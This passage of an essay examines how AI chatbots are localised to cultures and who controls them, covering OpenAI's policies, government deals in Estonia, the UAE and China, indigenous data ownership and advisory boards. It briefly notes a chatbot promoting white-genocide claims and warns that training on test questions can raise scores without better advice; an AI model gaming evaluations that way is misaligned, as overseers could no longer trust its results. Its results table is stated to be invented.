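Even when the facts are settled, a model can favour one side by how it presents them. One answer might begin with the parents' lack of a pension, and another with the money the daughter could send home from her new job. Both could contain the same facts and still push her in opposite directions. OpenAI lets localisation change tone but not the balance of facts, and the order of the facts seems to be part of both. A developer could test for this by asking readers which choice each version favours, as well as checking that every fact appears.

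OpenAI also added a hard rule in October 2025 on respecting users' ties to other people. OpenAI says in its release notes that the rule discourages language that could contribute to isolation, with examples that include relationship advice. The rule seems to count against the advice Barkin's friend received, to consider cutting off relatives, at least when a model offers it too readily. But a model that applied the rule mechanically might encourage the daughter to stay close to a father who hits her.

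If the father uses force or takes away her identity papers, the floor is decisive, and a model should tell her how to get help. If he threatens to stop paying her brother's school fees, none of the three floors determines what she should do.

### A bribe that everyone pays

Suppose a clerk won't process a shopkeeper's permit without a small payment. Everyone in the town pays, and the shopkeeper asks a chatbot how much to offer. Kazeev and Phan's floor forbids the model from helping, because bribes make the law less predictable and shift burdens onto other people. OpenAI's hard rules against breaking the law also support refusing. Human rights treaties have little to do with small bribes, although nearly every country has joined a separate UN convention against corruption.

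People who pay bribes don't necessarily approve of them. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but people can believe that and still resent having to use them. In another survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, which is closer to approval. Kazeev and Phan think such attitudes are a rational response to bad institutions, and that a model that adopted them would help those institutions survive.

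The model can still tell the shopkeeper the official fee, how to ask for a receipt and where to complain. It can also truthfully say that many people in the town pay. But if it adds that they usually put the money inside the application folder, it is also explaining how to do it. The line between fact and assistance is unclear here, so a developer has to judge how much practical detail the model should give.

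Not everyone who pays a bribe is corrupt. A mother whose child won't get a hospital bed without a payment is closer to a victim of extortion, and Kazeev and Phan's point about shifting burdens onto others doesn't fit her well. If she can't get help in time, a model that simply refuses her request may protect the rule of law but harm her child. It should at least explain her rights and the legal risk, and direct her to whoever can act fastest.

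### A law against discussing homosexuality

Russia banned "propaganda" of "non-traditional sexual relations" to children in 2013 and extended the ban to all ages in 2022. In 2012, the Human Rights Committee had found that an earlier regional ban violated an activist's freedom of expression. A developer that follows human rights should therefore resist such a law as far as it can. OpenAI's general position in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) was that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model is causing significant harm.

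OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec bars localisation from overriding most of the company's rules "except as it relates to legal compliance", and a disclosure rule requires that users be told about the resulting omissions. These rules matter for any version of ChatGPT made with a government, such as the one journalists have reported for the United Arab Emirates.

Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to omit something from laws that require it to assert a falsehood. Europe's "right to be forgotten", for example, requires search engines to remove some links about individuals. They think developers should comply with laws that require omissions, read them as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission in the answer. If the law forbids that disclosure, the developer should publish a general description of the legal limits in that country. If a law requires a falsehood, the model should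 decline to discuss the subject, provided the law permits silence. If the law requires the model to speak, the developer has to obey or leave the market, and only leaving meets Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard.

This distinction is sensible, but omissions can also mislead. Suppose a teenager asks whether anyone in his country's history was gay, and the model names nobody. He would probably conclude that nobody was. If the answer included a notice, he would at least know that the law had removed something. But the answer would still change the balance of facts, so an omission required by law is an exception to OpenAI's rule on localisation, even when the company discloses it.

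Disclosure can also create risks. A notice that the model has withheld information about homosexuality could expose a user whose family reads his phone. The law might also require the model to withhold advice on preventing HIV, which is surely safety-critical. In its February 2026 policy, OpenAI promises access to safety-critical information and provides for omissions required by law, but it doesn't explain which has priority.

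Leaving the country would keep the developer from taking part in censorship, but it would also deprive gay users there of a source of help. Staying is easier to defend if the omissions are narrow, users can see them and the model can still give health and safety advice. If the law required the model to call gay people diseased, the developer should leave, because the model would be harming the people it was supposed to help.

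### The objection that the floor is another local norm

Critics can object that a developer who uses any of the three floors is still imposing somebody's culture. Kazeev and Phan raise this objection to their own position: accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness may be a bundle of Western, post-Enlightenment values. Neuman similarly argues that models that consistently appeal to rights, tolerance and equality may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism or the professional norms of educational and technological institutions. In Neuman's view, calling these models unbiased would make one historical morality the standard for judging all the others.

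People have objected from the start that human rights are Western. Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration in 1948, partly because of its provisions on marriage and changing one's religion. But the drafters were not all Western. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, is generally credited with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. Many non-Western governments, including Indonesia's, have since ratified the main human rights treaties. Ratification is only modest evidence of what ordinary Indonesians think, though, and some governments have ratified with reservations about religious law.

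A better reply is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is right or who may use it. If a daughter in Surabaya says that her father has no right to lock her up, a developer that dismisses her claim as foreign is taking his side in an argument between two Indonesians.

Kazeev and Phan reply that their floor, whatever its origin, differs in structure from other values because it doesn't depend on what a population prefers. Reality determines whether a claim is accurate, and results determine whether advice is competent. This argument works well for accuracy, since a country's distrust of a vaccine doesn't change how effective it is. It works less well for competence, because someone has to choose which results count.

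Honesty is a harder case, because cultural groups differ on whether patients should be told they are gravely ill. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 elderly people in Los Angeles whether doctors should tell a patient about a diagnosis of metastatic cancer. Among European Americans, 87 per cent said yes, compared with 47 per cent of Korean Americans. Some Korean Americans preferred doctors to tell the family. An evaluator can test whether a model misled a patient, but the test can't show that the patient ought to hear the diagnosis from a chatbot. A model could ask patients how much they want to know, without lying to them, which respects both honesty and the family's custom better than blunt disclosure or false reassurance.

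Lawfulness has a similar limit, because a cruel law can be perfectly predictable. Kazeev and Phan recognise that unjust laws are a separate problem, but to identify them a developer needs to supplement their floor of lawfulness with a more openly moral standard. Human rights are the obvious candidate.

The objection leaves developers to decide how much to put in the floor. Rules against violence and false medical claims are relatively easy to defend across cultures, but they do little to protect the gay man and the obedient wife. Equality in marriage would protect them better, but it would override more people's sincere beliefs. Kazeev and Phan sensibly want developers to publish the floor with their reasons and let affected communities challenge it. But in a public consultation, a gay man or a religious dissenter may be unable to say safely why he needs a higher floor.

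## Who controls the model: governments, companies and community-owned projects

A dissenter who manages to object still has to reach someone who can change the model, usually the company that trained it. Sometimes a government can order or buy a change, and occasionally a community owns enough of the data to set its own terms. All three claim, on different grounds, to act for the people the model affects.

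### Governments as customers

Very few governments can train a leading model themselves. Most can influence one only by regulating or contracting with its developer. OpenAI has offered such contracts since 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026), reported that the programme had eleven members in January 2026, each with a different deal. Norway and the United Arab Emirates agreed to data centres, while Estonia put an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools.

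OpenAI reports that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us". A sovereign model is normally one that a state or national institution builds or adapts under its own control. OpenAI's partners have less control, because the company still trains the underlying model and decides when to replace it. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes OpenAI's programme for these partners as helping governments "in coordination with the U.S. government" and as "rooted in democratic values", although its first partner, the UAE, is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

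### The Estonian school app

Estonia is a good test of a government's claim to control a model because conditions there are favourable. A foundation, AI Leap, runs the country's school AI programme. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, the education ministry, researchers at local universities and OpenAI tailored the app together. Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* explains that a student who asks about the chemical properties of metals gets a question back, such as what they already know about the topic. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* mentions "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture", which suggests that much of the localisation happens in run-time instructions, the part of a model's behaviour that a ministry can most easily inspect and reverse.

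The government also bargained with OpenAI and Google, which had to agree not to train their models on student data. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* quotes the Estonian side as saying it is ready to negotiate with a European supplier as soon as one has a suitable model. Schools can decline to take part. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has independently assessed the programme's risks, and AI Leap publishes an overview of that assessment on its website.

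Students can ignore the app, and many do. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 7,700 had activated accounts by March 2026, that just under half of those used the app each week, and that nobody yet knows its effect on learning. In ERR News' *AI Leap project lead*, the programme's head told the public broadcaster that students found the app "really annoying" and that some had decided not to use AI at all. This is a minor embarrassment for the programme, but also a form of accountability.

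The government's claim is still incomplete. Most of the students are too young to vote for the parliament that oversees the ministry, and tens of thousands of Estonia's residents cannot vote for it because they hold no country's citizenship. More than a quarter of residents speak Russian as their first language. "Estonian teaching and culture" matters little in a chemistry lesson but more if a Russian-speaking student asks how to talk about a grandfather who served in the Soviet army. The app should not change the facts of the Soviet occupation to suit the family, but the tone of the answer is partly a choice, and the ministry has more say in it than the family does.

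### A version for the UAE's government

In February 2026, on the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, Albergotti (2026) reported on a more contentious case for the news site Semafor in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI officials told him that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government to use, but confirmed nothing else about its purpose.

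Unnamed people familiar with the work told Albergotti that OpenAI was building the version with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and that it would accommodate the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That hope doesn't show that OpenAI had agreed to build such a chatbot, and the two sides were still working out the details. OpenAI's policy statement mentions Estonia and unnamed "other countries", but not the UAE.

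OpenAI planned to keep the ordinary ChatGPT available in the UAE, adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when that happened. Some of these protections might not apply to the government version, because OpenAI's promise not to change the balance of facts covers its own consumer products. OpenAI's red lines apply everywhere and forbid large-scale manipulation, but it isn't clear that they would stop a model from praising a ruling family.

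If only officials use the government version, it will affect the public indirectly, but the effect could still be considerable, since officials may use it to summarise complaints or draft replies to them. The business relationship is a further problem because it gives OpenAI financial reasons to keep this customer happy. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, and an investment company that G42 backs bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

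Later announcements have not clarified what happened to the project. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes a related government initiative whose first pilot deals with food imports and leaves final decisions to officials. Another G42 company, Inception42, has worked with Microsoft on Seraj, an Arabic model based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and intended for governments and businesses. Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI* lists cultural knowledge and "safety scenarios" among its training data. A safety scenario could teach a model to handle a suicidal user carefully or to avoid criticising a sheikh. The announcement doesn't specify which scenarios the developers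 used or connect Seraj with the version that Albergotti described.

### China's rule on socialist core values

China's government can influence models through regulation, without a contract. In August 2023, its internet regulator brought in rules that require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The rules also forbid output that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image.

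The official list of these values has twelve entries, including democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. A developer in Estonia could accept most of them, but under the Chinese rule the state decides what the words mean and can punish developers who interpret them differently. According to Ball and Hackemann, the regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They cite studies in which DeepSeek's and Baidu's chatbots refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

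The effects extend beyond China. Ball and Hackemann also cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censors had already filtered so much of the available text. The developers probably did not intend this. Ball and Hackemann add that a company that wants to sell in a strict country may apply that country's rules to all its users to save the cost of a separate version.

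### When a state can speak for its people

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, ask whose values a national model contains and "with what degree of democratic legitimacy". They also propose a way to score a country's control over AI:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D, C, M and N are the country's capacities in data, computing power, models and norms, each between 0 and 1. The weights reflect the government's priorities and add up to 1. N stands for building in local languages, values and cultural priorities, and it rises with spending. If the four weights are equal and a country raises N from 0.2 to 0.8, its sovereignty score rises by 0.15. The increase is the same whether a parliament, a royal family or a firm of consultants chose the values. The formula therefore leaves out who chooses the values, which is the question Singh and Sengupta had raised, and a country could score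 highly with norms that most of its people reject.

A better test of a state's claim is whether it has elections, courts and freedom to dissent. Elections let people authorise a government and remove it. They give voters only rough control, since nobody in Estonia votes on how a chatbot should address teenagers, but a minister who approves an unpopular app risks losing votes. Courts protect people whom elections don't help, such as a gay man whose neighbours would vote for a model that called him sick. Freedom to dissent supports both, because voters and judges can't correct a problem if nobody is allowed to describe it.

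Support for a government is hard to measure where people cannot freely criticise it. Many Emiratis may well approve of their rulers and want a chatbot that respects them, but UAE law punishes people for insulting the state, so a survey would not reliably distinguish approval from caution. The country's Federal National Council only advises the government, and citizens on a list of approved voters elect half of its members. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners with no vote, although a chatbot for public services would affect them too.

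An undemocratic government can still supply the local dialect, the school calendar and the tenancy law, and a developer who refused this help would leave residents with defaults that they had not authorised either. A government's claim is weakest when the subject is the government itself, even if it was elected, because it has an obvious interest in the answer. Ball and Hackemann mention that the Trump administration pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. An elected government has a good claim to direct the tutor in state schools, but a much weaker claim to direct what adults read about the president.

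It may also be unclear which government should decide. Singh and Sengupta point out that India's central government owns the AI infrastructure, while cultural acceptability and linguistic inclusion are often matters for the states. An elected central government could tune a model for all of India and, in doing so, override Tamil Nadu's elected government on a matter that belongs to the state.

### When alignment becomes censorship

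Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment is a dual-use technology, like nuclear physics. As researchers get better at stopping models from explaining how to build bombs, they also make it easier for a government to stop models from discussing a massacre.

They recognise that societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places, so they set a narrow test for misuse. Alignment counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information. It also counts if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see the decision or do anything about it.

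China's ban on discussing Tiananmen fails the human rights test. The Estonian app passes both parts, as far as outsiders can tell. The UAE version would pass if it only wrote good Emirati Arabic, but not if it hid lawful criticism of the monarchy from people who couldn't know it was doing so. The verdict therefore depends on details that governments and companies often keep secret. Ball and Hackemann want developers to show their methods to independent auditors and researchers to build tests that work without a developer's help.

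Their test helps identify censorship but was not meant to judge localisation in general. A model that gently advised every Indonesian daughter to obey her father might violate no recognised right and serve no powerful clique, but it would still favour one side of a dispute among Indonesians.

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments don't need alignment to censor AI, because they can ban foreign models, as China does. A government may still prefer a model that politely leaves something out, because that is harder to notice than a ban. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards would be more useful to criminals and more dangerous to vulnerable users.

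### National models and national positions

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives governments a reason to doubt that they can avoid these arguments by using a model from their own country. Chupilkin gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. Each model had to support, oppose or abstain, judging only the content and not representing any country. He then compared the models' votes with those of real states.

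His simpler measure scores opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. For a model and a country that voted on the same N resolutions, the agreement is:

S = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / 4N

Suppose a model and a country vote the same way on two resolutions, one abstains while the other supports a third, and they take opposite sides on a fourth. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 4, so the agreement is 1 − 5/16, or about 0.69. The measure's weakness is that a model that supports nearly every resolution will agree with any country that does the same, such as China, which supported 84.8 per cent of these resolutions. Chupilkin therefore also used a statistical method that gives more weight to the resolutions that best separate one group of countries from another. The last column of the table shows which of the Security Council's five permanent members is closest by that method.

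| Model | Developer's country | Support for all resolutions | Support where the US opposed and China and Russia supported | Closest permanent member, 2001–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia |
| DeepSeek | China | 37.8% | 36.1% | France |

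By this method, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member. On the simpler measure, the three American models were closest to China instead of Russia, so which country was nearest deserves little weight. The finding that the American models were far from their own government is more reliable, because both methods produced it.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5 has Russian sympathies. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food that 187 countries had backed and the United States had voted against. A model will tend to support a text that condemns hunger, whereas a diplomat also considers the clauses on trade and technology transfer. Chupilkin used one English prompt and collected one answer per resolution, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. He also used only resolutions that had passed, which makes a high rate of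 support less surprising.

His results still count against the assumption that a model's answers reflect the views of its home government. DeepSeek's answers opposed almost half of the resolutions, although China supported most of them. Yet other researchers found that its answers on Tiananmen and Taiwan follow the party's line. Both findings can be true if a state can get the answers it wants on subjects it specifically trains or filters for, while the model's answers on everything else come from its general training. A ministry that buys a domestic model for family counselling would therefore have to test its family advice, because the developer's location would reveal very little about it.

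### What a company can claim

Companies have the most direct control over the model. They select the annotators, write the constitution and can change the default answer for everyone in an afternoon. No one elected them, so the most obvious justification for their control is that users can leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished leaving an organisation from staying and complaining to it. The daughter with the job offer can leave fairly easily if she dislikes the chatbot's advice, unlike a pupil whose school has chosen it. But the company learns almost nothing from her departure, since it can't tell from its figures whether a user left over family values or the price. The alternatives may also be similar, since all three chatbots that Barkin tried treated *malu* as a private emotion.

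Ball and Hackemann put more faith in competition. They argue that no single model will be neutral, so users need a range of models, as readers need a range of newspapers. Whether competition serves a minority depends on the number of competitors. Suppose that users care only about family advice, that 80 in 100 want plain speaking and 20 want patience, and that companies with the same default share their users equally. If four companies already recommend plain speaking, a fifth would get 16 users by copying them and 20 by recommending patience, so the minority gets its model. But a minority of 5 in 100 would have to wait until nineteen companies were competing for the other 95. Ball and Hackemann say that only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, dominate the market. Real users also care about price and quality, which makes a company even less likely to compete on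 its family advice.

Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than building a leading one, so smaller firms may fill some of these gaps. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000, and that the telecoms company Indosat is building one for Indonesian languages. He suggests that sovereignty may be "less about control and more about choice". This is plausible, but it matters who is choosing. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. This gives the Saudi state a new supplier, but it doesn't necessarily give Saudi dissidents more choice.

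Companies can also point to their published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec lets outsiders compare what the company promised with what its models do, which makes breaches harder to excuse. But publication doesn't give users any power over the rules. When OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, Indonesians could read the new version but could not have blocked it. At xAI the owner's influence is more personal. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Ball and Hackemann add that Grok promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. OpenAI's process is clearly better, but users have no guarantee that it will stay better, because it depends on the people who run the company.

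A company can gain some legitimacy by working for a legitimate government. In Estonian schools, OpenAI works under a contract with an elected government, and voters can punish ministers who agree to bad terms. That authority covers only the work under contract, so OpenAI acts on its own when an Estonian adult asks the ordinary ChatGPT about her marriage. Good regulation could reduce this problem, as it does for car designers, but only if the regulators are accountable to the people affected. American regulators are not accountable to Indonesians, and Indonesia has to persuade a foreign company to take Indonesian regulators seriously.

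### A regional model for Latin America

People who trust neither governments nor companies sometimes propose that communities own the model. Latam-GPT is among the largest attempts at something similar. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, which launched in February 2026 with the backing of 65 institutions from 15 countries. Its founders presented it as "the first model developed by and for Latin America". In *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, Levy Daniel (2026) praises the collaboration and the carefully selected regional text, but doubts that the project provides as much independence as its publicity suggests.

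Its developers started from Llama, Meta's open model, and trained it further on Latin American material. Few institutions could afford to train a model from scratch, but the developers inherit whatever Llama learned about families, and further training may change only part of it. They also use Amazon's computers. To collect conversations for training, they built a public chatbot, Copuchat, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Meta can't take the existing model away from them because it has released Llama's weights, but Amazon and OpenAI could raise their prices or end the service.

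Funding is another weakness. Two development banks and the Chilean science ministry paid for the project's launch, but Levy Daniel found no published plan for funding it after that, or for keeping contributors who may be working unpaid. In November 2026, the same ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI on using AI in government and training civil servants, with support from the US Department of Commerce. The ministry apparently sees no conflict between paying for a regional model and turning to an American company for everyday work, although the agreement doesn't commit anyone to buy anything. Levy Daniel expects many Latin Americans to make the same choice.

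Latam-GPT is also less of a community project than its slogan implies. The 65 institutions taking part include universities, governments and civil society groups, and they surely know more about the region than a team in California does. But ordinary Latin Americans did not choose them and cannot remove them. A Mapuche family in southern Chile gains a say only if one of the institutions is accountable to it. The project's claim to be community-owned rests mainly on knowledge and good intentions, which a well-run company can also have.

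### Owning the data

Indigenous peoples have developed a stricter idea of ownership, largely because outsiders had often studied them and kept the results. First Nations in Canada set out the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, while planning a national health survey. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about its members, much as a person owns their medical history. It controls how others collect and use the information, has access to it wherever it is held, and preferably holds the data itself, since rights over a file are hard to enforce when it is on someone else's computer.

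The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply more widely. The four principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were a response to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. Open data mostly helps people who have the computers and staff to exploit it. A small community that publishes its recordings may later have to pay a foreign company for a product made from them.

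Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand owned by five Māori tribes, or iwi, has put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences, and about 2,500 of them produced more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser and turned down companies that wanted the data. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it looks after the recordings on the speakers' behalf and allows uses that benefit Māori. New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, so it is understandable that their grandchildren would object to paying a technology company to use the language.

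Mukherjee and Mathew want to extend this kind of ownership to models, with language communities defining and managing a model's purpose themselves. They fear that even well-meant consultation can become tokenistic. Ownership gives a community powers that an advisory role does not. Te Hiku can refuse a request, attach conditions to a licence, and decline to renew it if a company breaks them. A panel of Māori advisers inside the same company could object just as strongly, but the company could go ahead anyway.

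But owning data gives a community much less control over models than it may appear to. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, some of it in Māori. Members of Te Hiku's team objected publicly, but the licence on their own recordings could not cover speech that OpenAI had found elsewhere. Withholding data keeps it from developers only if they can't get it another way, and a model trained on little Māori will work badly for Māori speakers. And 300 hours of speech can train a program to recognise words, but does little to determine how a chatbot answers a daughter who asks about her parents. For that, the community would have to control the post-training too, and Mukherjee and Mathew concede that nobody has yet made the investment needed for communities to control pre-training.

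Community ownership also requires someone to decide who belongs and who speaks for the rest. Most Māori live in towns and cities, often far from their iwi's land, and some have lost touch with their iwi. The OCAP principles belong to First Nations and don't automatically cover Inuit or Métis people in Canada. A community member may also want to publish recordings of her grandmother that the community would prefer to keep private.

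Suppose the Minangkabau of West Sumatra set up a body to own a chatbot for their own families. They trace descent and pass on ancestral land through women, but the clan heads who would probably sit on its board are men. Such a body could understand Minangkabau families far better than OpenAI does, and could reject any change OpenAI proposed. But a woman who wanted the chatbot to take her side against her uncle might be using one that he helped control.

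## How a local advisory board's advice could change a model

Most local boards would advise on a model they don't own, and the developer's staff would decide what to do with the advice. Suppose a developer sets up a board in Jakarta to improve how its chatbot answers Indonesians who ask about family disputes. To change the chatbot's answers, the board's advice has to pass through about ten steps, from the board's mandate to a later audit, and someone can block or distort it at each one. Companies and researchers already carry out some of these steps, while others are only proposals.

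### Setting up the board

The developer first writes a mandate that limits what the board may discuss, and this can settle much of the outcome. A board that may advise only on "language and politeness" can ask the chatbot to address older men as *Bapak*, but it can't object when the chatbot suggests cutting off relatives. Companies have some practice in setting such limits. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that most leading AI organisations have begun to experiment with public consultations on their policies or models. A mandate that the board negotiated and the developer could not change alone would be safer, but for AI models this is only a proposal.

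Whoever chooses the members can also bias the result. The developer's staff in Jakarta probably know professors, clerics and company founders, but few women who left home against their parents' wishes. Even careful researchers are known to recruit through existing contacts. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, described a worse version in American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, where officials hand-picked a few residents for boards on which the established members could easily outvote them.

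Staff usually write the agenda and choose the evidence, so they can keep a board busy with small matters. Arnstein reports that housewives in poor areas repeatedly asked for small playgrounds in surveys. Most did not know what else was possible, such as free health insurance, and assumed that a modest request had a better chance. If nobody tells the Jakarta board that the developer can retrain the model, its members may likewise ask only for a small change, such as a more polite greeting.

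Board members should see a sample of the chatbot's real answers in Indonesian, including bad ones, and a list of changes the developer could make. Researchers already show people samples of a model's output. The developer could go further by giving members the right to demand more samples, or to hire a technical adviser whom it can't dismiss. Arnstein records that federal officials eventually urged cities to let residents' groups hire their own technicians, after a study found residents relying on city technicians they distrusted.

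Board members can also distort the discussion themselves. If the younger ones won't contradict an elderly cleric, the minutes will record general agreement that the chatbot should defer to elders, but the board will have reached that answer by deferring to an elder. Collecting written opinions before anyone speaks would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### When majority votes go round in a circle

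A board may not agree on one recommendation even after an open discussion. Three members have to choose the chatbot's default for disputes that involve no danger, and they rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious teacher | Defer to elders | Present both views | Put the individual first |
| Family counsellor | Present both views | Put the individual first | Defer to elders |
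| Student organiser | Put the individual first | Defer to elders | Present both views |

The student gave this odd-looking ranking because she thinks a list of views leaves young people as stuck as they were before. She would rather they got clear advice they could reject.

The teacher and the student prefer deferring to elders over presenting both views. The teacher and the counsellor prefer presenting both views over putting the individual first. But the counsellor and the student prefer putting the individual first over deferring to elders. Whichever option the board recommends, there is another that two of its three members prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785.

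The chair could hold a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the remaining option. With these rankings, the option the chair leaves out of the first vote always wins the second, so the chair would in effect choose the outcome.

A points system such as the Borda count gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a last. Here, every option gets three points. Someone could break the tie by proposing a fourth option, "present both views, starting with the elders'". With four options, a first choice is worth three points. If all three members rank the new option just below "present both views", presenting both views wins with six points, while deferring to elders gets five and putting the individual first gets four. The members still rank the original options in the same order, so whoever drafts the list can influence the result.

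The developer can't avoid this by having members compare pairs of answers instead of voting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, the usual kind of reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. This favours compromise answers that no group strongly dislikes, but they may be bland. Language models also often produce near-copies of an answer, which can change the scores.

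The board could instead require a unanimous vote to change the chatbot's current default. That would end the circle, but it would favour whatever the developer chose before the board existed. If the default is to put the individual first, the board would keep the option the teacher likes least.

Further discussion would help if it led the student to prefer presenting both views to deferring to elders. Presenting both views would then beat each of the other options by two votes to one. But the student, the board's youngest member, would have to give way, and the others may have worn her down without persuading her.

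The best solution is probably to split the question. If a user asks how to keep the peace, the chatbot could explain how to avoid offending elders. If she has already decided, it could support her, and in other cases it could present both views. Someone would then have to decide which questions belong in which group. The board's members could also publish their disagreement, or ask the developer to record the minority's position in the model's constitution, but the developer might then make the choice for them.

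A larger board could have the same trouble. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) contains an example in which 23 people rank three options. One option gets the most first choices, nine. A different option wins a run-off between the top two by 12 votes to 11, and the option left out of the run-off narrowly wins a Borda count. A board should therefore choose its voting method before it knows its members' views. Arrow's theorem shows that no method for ranking three or more options satisfies every reasonable condition, so the board would still have to decide which drawback to accept.

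### From a vague recommendation to a test

Suppose the student comes to agree, and the board writes that the chatbot "should respect Indonesian family values and present both sides". The daughter with the job offer and her father could each quote this sentence against the other. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for its Model Spec. For each rule, a reader should be able to take a realistic question and write an answer that another reader can recognise as clearly following or breaking the rule.

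If the board doesn't do this work, the developer's staff will, and they will decide what "respect" means. Some rewording is normal. When Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles in 2023, it removed duplicates and slightly altered the wording before training a research model on the results, as Ovadya and colleagues note. But staff who are free to reword "respect" could turn it into obedience or into good manners. A usable rule might read:

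> When an adult in Indonesia describes a family disagreement without saying what kind of advice they want, explain how they could raise the matter both directly and through a relative, and give a likely drawback of each. Leave the decision to them. Do not suggest ending contact with relatives unless they ask about it. If they describe violence, threats or confinement, do not apply this rule, and help them get to safety.

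OpenAI also attaches short examples to its rules, usually one answer that complies and one that doesn't. In the daughter's case, a compliant answer would explain what might happen if she told her parents herself or asked her aunt to tell them. The board would need two non-compliant answers, one telling her to stop visiting if her parents object and one telling her that a good daughter waits for permission, because the chatbot could make either mistake.

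The developer then needs a scoring guide, which is a list of questions for marking an answer. For ordinary disputes, an answer would pass only if a marker could say yes to all four of these:

- Does it describe both a direct approach and one through a relative?
- Does it give a likely cost of each?
- Does it leave the decision to the user?
- Does it avoid raising the idea of ending contact?

Board members could write 200 test questions about ordinary disputes, varying the user's sex, religion and region. They could write another 50 in which the user is in danger, with a separate guide for checking whether the answer puts safety first. The developer would run the questions on the old model, train it to follow the new rule, and run them again. The results might look like this, though the numbers are invented.

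| Test questions | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary disputes | 62 (31%) | 148 (74%) |
| 50 users in danger | 47 (94%) | 41 (82%) |

The board got the change it asked for, but the model may now also favour family harmony too much when a father hits his daughter. The six extra failures out of 50 could be partly due to chance, so the developer should test the new model on many more questions of this kind before releasing it. If the developer had tested only ordinary disputes, it would have reported a clear success. The board should also keep some test questions secret from the developer, because training on them can raise the score without improving the advice.

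### Automatic scores from community judgements

A developer that tests every new version on thousands of answers will want a program to mark them. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with images. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine participants from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community discussed two objects, which in the British workshops were the guide cane and the braille notetaker. Participants looked at 10 to 16 images of each object, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether each image could represent the object to the public. They then listed the features that mattered most.

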